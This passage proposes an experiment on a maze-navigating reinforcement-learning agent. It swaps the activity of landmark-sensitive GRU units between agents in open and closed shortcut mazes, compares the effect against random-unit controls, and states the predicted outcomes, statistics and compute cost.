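The landmark-sensitive units separate the two routes better than other units do, so they are obvious candidates for the ablation that Liu and Borisyuk proposed. Liu and Borisyuk also note that some units in reinforcement learning networks become less informative over training. If the other units in the GRU are nearly inactive, removing them will have little effect, and the landmark-sensitive units will seem especially important just because they are active.

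The following design would test whether the landmark-sensitive units really guide the agent's route.

1. **Choose the units.** Replay one long route with the shortcut open and again with it closed, and rank the 64 units by how much their activity differs. This keeps position and heading constant. Take the top eight. The usual threshold of 20 would select too many units in a well-trained agent, where even the average score is higher than that. Use different starting positions for choosing and testing.
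2. **Swap their activity.** Put two copies of the agent at the same starting point, one in the open maze and one in the closed maze. Force both along the same path until the middle of the corridor wall is out of view. Then copy the eight units' activity from one agent to the other, hold it for about ten steps, and let the agent choose its own route.
3. **Run the controls.** Shift 200 random sets of eight units by the same distance as in the swap. In a separate test, hold the landmark-sensitive units at their averages and compare the result with random sets whose activity varies equally strongly.

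The swap makes a specific prediction about where the agent will go:

| Possible role of the eight units | Open maze, activity from the closed maze | Closed maze, activity from the open maze |
|---|---|---|
| They determine the route | Agent heads for the permanent entrance | Agent heads for the blocked shortcut |
| They have no role, or other units duplicate them | Agent goes through the gap | Agent heads for the permanent entrance |
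| The swap only disrupts the network | Agent wanders | Agent wanders |

Both mazes are necessary because an agent might default to the permanent entrance whenever its memory is disturbed. It is much harder to explain why a disturbed agent would walk up to a closed wall it normally avoids.

Agents trained at $p = 0.8$ give the clearest test in the open maze because they normally take the shortcut almost every time. Agents trained at $p = 0.1$ take it about half the time, so each of their swapped runs should be compared with an unswapped run from the same starting point.

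Ten agents would be a reasonable number, because if the landmark-sensitive units were no different from random ones, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of having a larger effect than the median random set in all ten agents. With 200 test episodes for each of the 201 sets of units, the swap and its controls would take at most about 80 million time steps. Training 13 of these agents takes roughly as much experience, so the experiment is feasible.

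If swapping the eight units makes no difference, the next step is to fit a decoder to the other 56 and test whether it can predict if the shortcut is open. If it can, the information may be redundant, and the swap should be repeated with 16 units and then 32.
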